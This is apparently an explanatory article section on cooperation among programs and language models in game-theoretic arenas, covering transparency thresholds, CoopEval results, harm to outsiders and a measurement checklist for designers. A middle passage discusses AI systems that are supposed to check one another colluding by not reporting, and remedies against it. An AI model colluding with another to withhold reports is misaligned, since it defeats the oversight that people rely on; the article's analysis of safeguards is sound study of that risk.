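Two numbers describe each experiment. Transparency measures how much of the uncertainty about the opponent this information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Caution is the minimum certainty a program needs before it cooperates. With a caution of 0.8, it cooperates if there is at least an 80% probability that it would cooperate if given the opponent's identity.

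The experiments used eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Each player received 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 3 and the cooperator received −1. The researchers found the equilibria at each level of transparency and simulated which one a population would reach if successful programs became more common.

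Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When caution was 0.8 and information was based on how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was only 0.14 when caution was 0.5, but full cooperation required complete transparency when caution was 1.

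The transparency needed for full cooperation also depended on the kind of information. At a caution of 0.5, it was 0.07 with information based on the similarity of the programs' code, half the level needed with information about their behaviour.

These thresholds depend on the programs and payoffs, so a designer cannot simply copy them. They also depend on an unproven assumption about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

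Still, the results suggest that hiding a little more code could end cooperation rather than slightly reduce it. Partial information also weakens a program's protection against defectors. Unlike the original DupocBot, the version that acts on probabilities can cooperate with a defector if its information is misleading.

### Who bears the cost

Some players can lose even when the average payoff across all players is high. In CoopEval's public goods game, each player gets 1 if everybody defects and 1.5 if everybody cooperates. Under contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85. Claude's results varied greatly between repetitions, but on average it did worse than if everybody had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Players can reject a bad contract, but this doesn't protect a player who fails to recognise that the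 contract is bad.

Cooperation may also harm people outside the game. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, the suspects cooperate by staying silent, and the prosecutor would much prefer them to defect. Firms that agree to cut their output gain at their customers' expense. With the payoffs used here, mutual cooperation adds 2 to the players' combined payoff, so it does more harm than good if outsiders lose more than 2.

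Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as collusion of this kind. They are mainly concerned with arrangements in which AI systems are supposed to check or challenge one another. Each system can gain by reporting the other, but both do better if neither does. Greater transparency between the systems then helps them collude.

One remedy is to limit what the players can learn about each other while still letting the adjudicator inspect everything. But whether this works depends on how cautious the players are, which the designer does not control. In the experiments with information about behaviour, keeping transparency at 0.4 would have ruled out full cooperation at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.5. A more reliable safeguard is to allow undetectable changes, so that a player can switch from silence to reporting without altering anything the other player sees. By the theorem of Duclaux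 and colleagues mentioned earlier, the programs can then enforce no more than the base game does.

Outsiders could also take part in the decision. Under the approval mechanism, for example, a representative of the firms' customers could have a veto. The firms could then cooperate on matters such as safety standards, but the representative could block an agreement to raise prices.

### What to measure before relying on an arena

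A trial should use the same kinds of players, stakes and time limits as the real arena. The designer should measure:

- **Cooperation with and without the arena.** Some players cooperate anyway, so the arena should get credit only for the difference. For a one-shot arena, the first round between strangers matters most.
- **The payoff from the best deviation.** Pay testers for whatever they can earn against players who follow the recommended strategy, including by stalling or by misleading the adjudicator. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is at risk if any tester averages more than 2.
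- **The rate of accidental failure.** In the earlier example, a player with an outside offer of 2.2 should enter an arena with enforced defection only if failures are rarer than about 11%. If 26 independent trials all succeed, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below this. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 successful trials.
- **The consistency of the adjudicator.** Run the same match several times, then reword the submissions without changing their meaning. If a language model is the adjudicator, compare its decisions with those of other models and count its refusals.
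- **Each player's payoff.** Compare it with that player's BATNA, since an average can look good even when somebody would have done better by staying out.
- **The effect on outsiders.** Ask who would prefer the players to defect, and estimate what their cooperation would cost those people.

The designer should repeat the trial whenever the players or the adjudicator change. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o averaged 1.31 with a mediator while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 2.08, so results from one model may not hold for its replacement.
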